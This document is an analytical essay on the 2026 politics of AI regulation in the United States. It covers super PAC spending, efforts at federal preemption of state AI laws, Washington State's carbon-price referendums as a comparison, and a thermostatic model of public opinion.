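Two networks of super PACs, groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which is unrelated to the polling firm of the same name, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. AI groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

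The biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in New York City. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from campaign finance records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to adopt safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to oppose him, and Public First spent even more to support him.

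Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law and supports a moratorium on data centers. Bores and Lasher both supported AI safety rules, so the result isn't evidence that such rules are unpopular. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin has an interest in that account, but Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result.

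After the primaries, the industry's groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Graham in South Carolina, who lost. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

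Campaign money still matters. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. That can't change who wins, but it can earn the gratitude of people who will write the laws. Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, told the Newsweek event that the companies will "play both sides of the aisle" to keep regulation light. Voters will find it harder to punish a legislator who quietly agrees to a weaker definition in a bill than a candidate who is visibly close to the industry.

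### State laws and the fight over preemption

Preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the rules of a lower one, is the most direct threat to American AI safety rules because states wrote most of them. States often weakened these rules before passing them. California's governor vetoed a bill on safety testing in 2024 and signed a narrower one, based largely on disclosure, in 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December after negotiating lower fines. Colorado's legislature postponed its law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring. Public support may have helped these laws pass, but it didn't determine how strict they would be.

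Opponents have tried several times to override state laws at once.

| Date | Attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | The House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Republicans in Congress again sought to block enforcement of state laws | Congress didn't pass it |
| December 2025 | President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws | States kept passing them |
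| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats rejected it within hours |

*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second attempt, with language similar to what had failed in the summer. Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't cancel a state law by order. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

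Some Republicans have resisted too. The White House pressed Utah legislator Doug Fiefia to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia criticized AI money in politics during his state Senate campaign and still won the race in June.

The June draft is the most interesting attempt because it offered something in return. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a bill, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, that would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the plan did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI". A voter who wants AI companies tested could reasonably see the bill as a gain because it adds audits, or as a loss because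 it stops states from going further. Polls that ask whether people want safety rules don't show whether voters would prefer the federal audits or stricter state laws.

In late October 2026 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, and Colorado's law was being fought over in court, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an unsigned explainer on a small website. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since December 2025, and argues that no president or agency can erase them (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

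Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which makes a ban on state AI laws without federal requirements in return unlikely. A strong federal law would have to survive the veto of a president who wants light regulation, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so 34 senators can sustain his veto even if 80% of the public supports the law. A compromise like the June draft, which pairs some federal requirements with limits on the states, is more likely to become law.

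State governments can override towns' rules, just as the federal government might override states' rules. Miklian notes that state legislatures have increasingly done this, and that planning researchers see the same conflict over data centers. A legislature could cancel many of the limits that voters approved in November. Governors elected on promises to restrict data centers would probably veto such a bill, so the towns' limits look safer in Texas and Ohio than they did a year ago.

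### When voters faced a price: carbon in Washington State

No AI safety rule has yet burdened the public enough to test whether support for it lasts. Climate policy has, and Washington State is a useful case because its voters have voted on a carbon price three times. A carbon price makes companies pay for the greenhouse gases they emit, and they pass some of the cost on through fuel and energy prices.

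| Year | Proposal | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tax carbon, at $25 a ton by the second year, and cut other taxes by about as much | 41% | 59% |
| 2018 | Charge $15 a ton, rising each year, and spend the money on clean energy and the environment | 43% | 57% |
| 2024 | Repeal the carbon price that the legislature had passed in 2021 | 38% | 62% |

Between the second vote and the third, the legislature passed a law, without a public vote, that set a falling limit on the state's emissions and made companies buy permits. The state invests the proceeds. Hammon and Ionescu (2024), in *Planner's Guide to 2024 State and Local Ballot Outcomes*, report that the program had raised $2.3 billion by the time voters refused to repeal it.

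The program may have cost the average Washington household more than the $10 a month that halved support for data centers in POLITICO's poll. Washington has about three million households, and the program had run for 22 months. If companies had passed the whole $2.3 billion on to households, each would have paid about $35 a month. The real figure was presumably lower, because businesses and people from other states also buy fuel in Washington.

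A rule can survive a repeal vote even if voters would never have approved it in the first place. Washington voters chose "no" all three times, as unsure voters tend to, so the 2024 result doesn't prove that they had come to support the state's carbon price. But it does suggest that the first few years are the hardest for a costly rule, and that supporters gain an advantage once opponents are the ones proposing a change.

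Who benefits also matters. The 2016 proposal returned the money through tax cuts that few people would have noticed. By 2024 the money was paying for buses, conservation and wildfire protection, and repeal would have ended that funding, including a transport program due to provide $3 billion over 16 years. Opponents also had more money in 2018 than in 2024, as oil companies led a campaign of about $31 million against that year's measure.

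AI safety rules lack that advantage. Testing requirements raise no money to spend on buses, and the public can't see the disasters they prevent. But their drawbacks are also hard to see. Drivers can blame a carbon price for what they pay at the pump, while few users would notice that a new AI system arrived three months later than it might have. Such rules may last mainly because nobody outside the industry cares enough to remove them, which again leaves their fate to people who follow the details.

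Washington voters' support for climate policy had limits. On the day they voted to keep the carbon price, they also approved a measure requiring utilities to provide natural gas to anyone who requests it.

### What happens once the rules arrive

That pair of votes fits a theory of public opinion that the political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out in 1995. Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat. When policy is looser than people want, they ask for more of it, and when policy becomes stricter, they ask for less, as a thermostat turns off the heating once the room is warm. In symbols,

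*R* = *P\** − *P*

where *P\** is the amount of regulation the public wants, *P* is the amount it has, and *R* is how much more it asks for. If *P* rises and *P\** stays the same, *R* falls, although nobody's views have changed.

An invented example shows why this can mislead. Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 to 10. Of 100 voters, 15 prefer level 1, 25 prefer level 4, 40 prefer level 6 and 20 prefer level 9. The rules start at level 2.

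| Strictness of the rules | Want stricter rules | Want looser rules | Would vote to keep them rather than return to level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 15 | (starting point) |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 85 |
| 7 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

A law that moves the rules from level 2 to level 5 lowers support for stricter rules by 25 points, even though 85 voters prefer the law to the old rules. Newspapers might still call that drop a backlash. At level 7, 80 voters want looser rules, but 60 would reject a full repeal that returned the rules to level 2. They include the 40 voters whose ideal is level 6, which is much closer to 7 than to 2. Washington's voters may have been in a similar position in 2024.

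The theory predicts that the large majorities for "more regulation" of AI will shrink after a serious safety law passes. Opponents will then cite the drop as proof that the law has failed. Pollsters could avoid that confusion by asking every year whether people would keep, loosen or repeal the law.

Under this theory, the rules also have some protection, since a government that weakens them should increase demand for stronger ones. But this works only if people notice the change. Few voters know what their state requires of AI developers, so a state could weaken its rules a lot before the public reacts. The response should be stronger for data centers, because people can see them. Opposition did rise as companies announced more of them, which fits the theory.

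Recent decisions allow a better test. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centers. If opinion is thermostatic, opposition in those states should level off or fall while it keeps growing elsewhere. If it keeps rising there too, the public must now want fewer data centers than before, and pausing permits will not calm voters.
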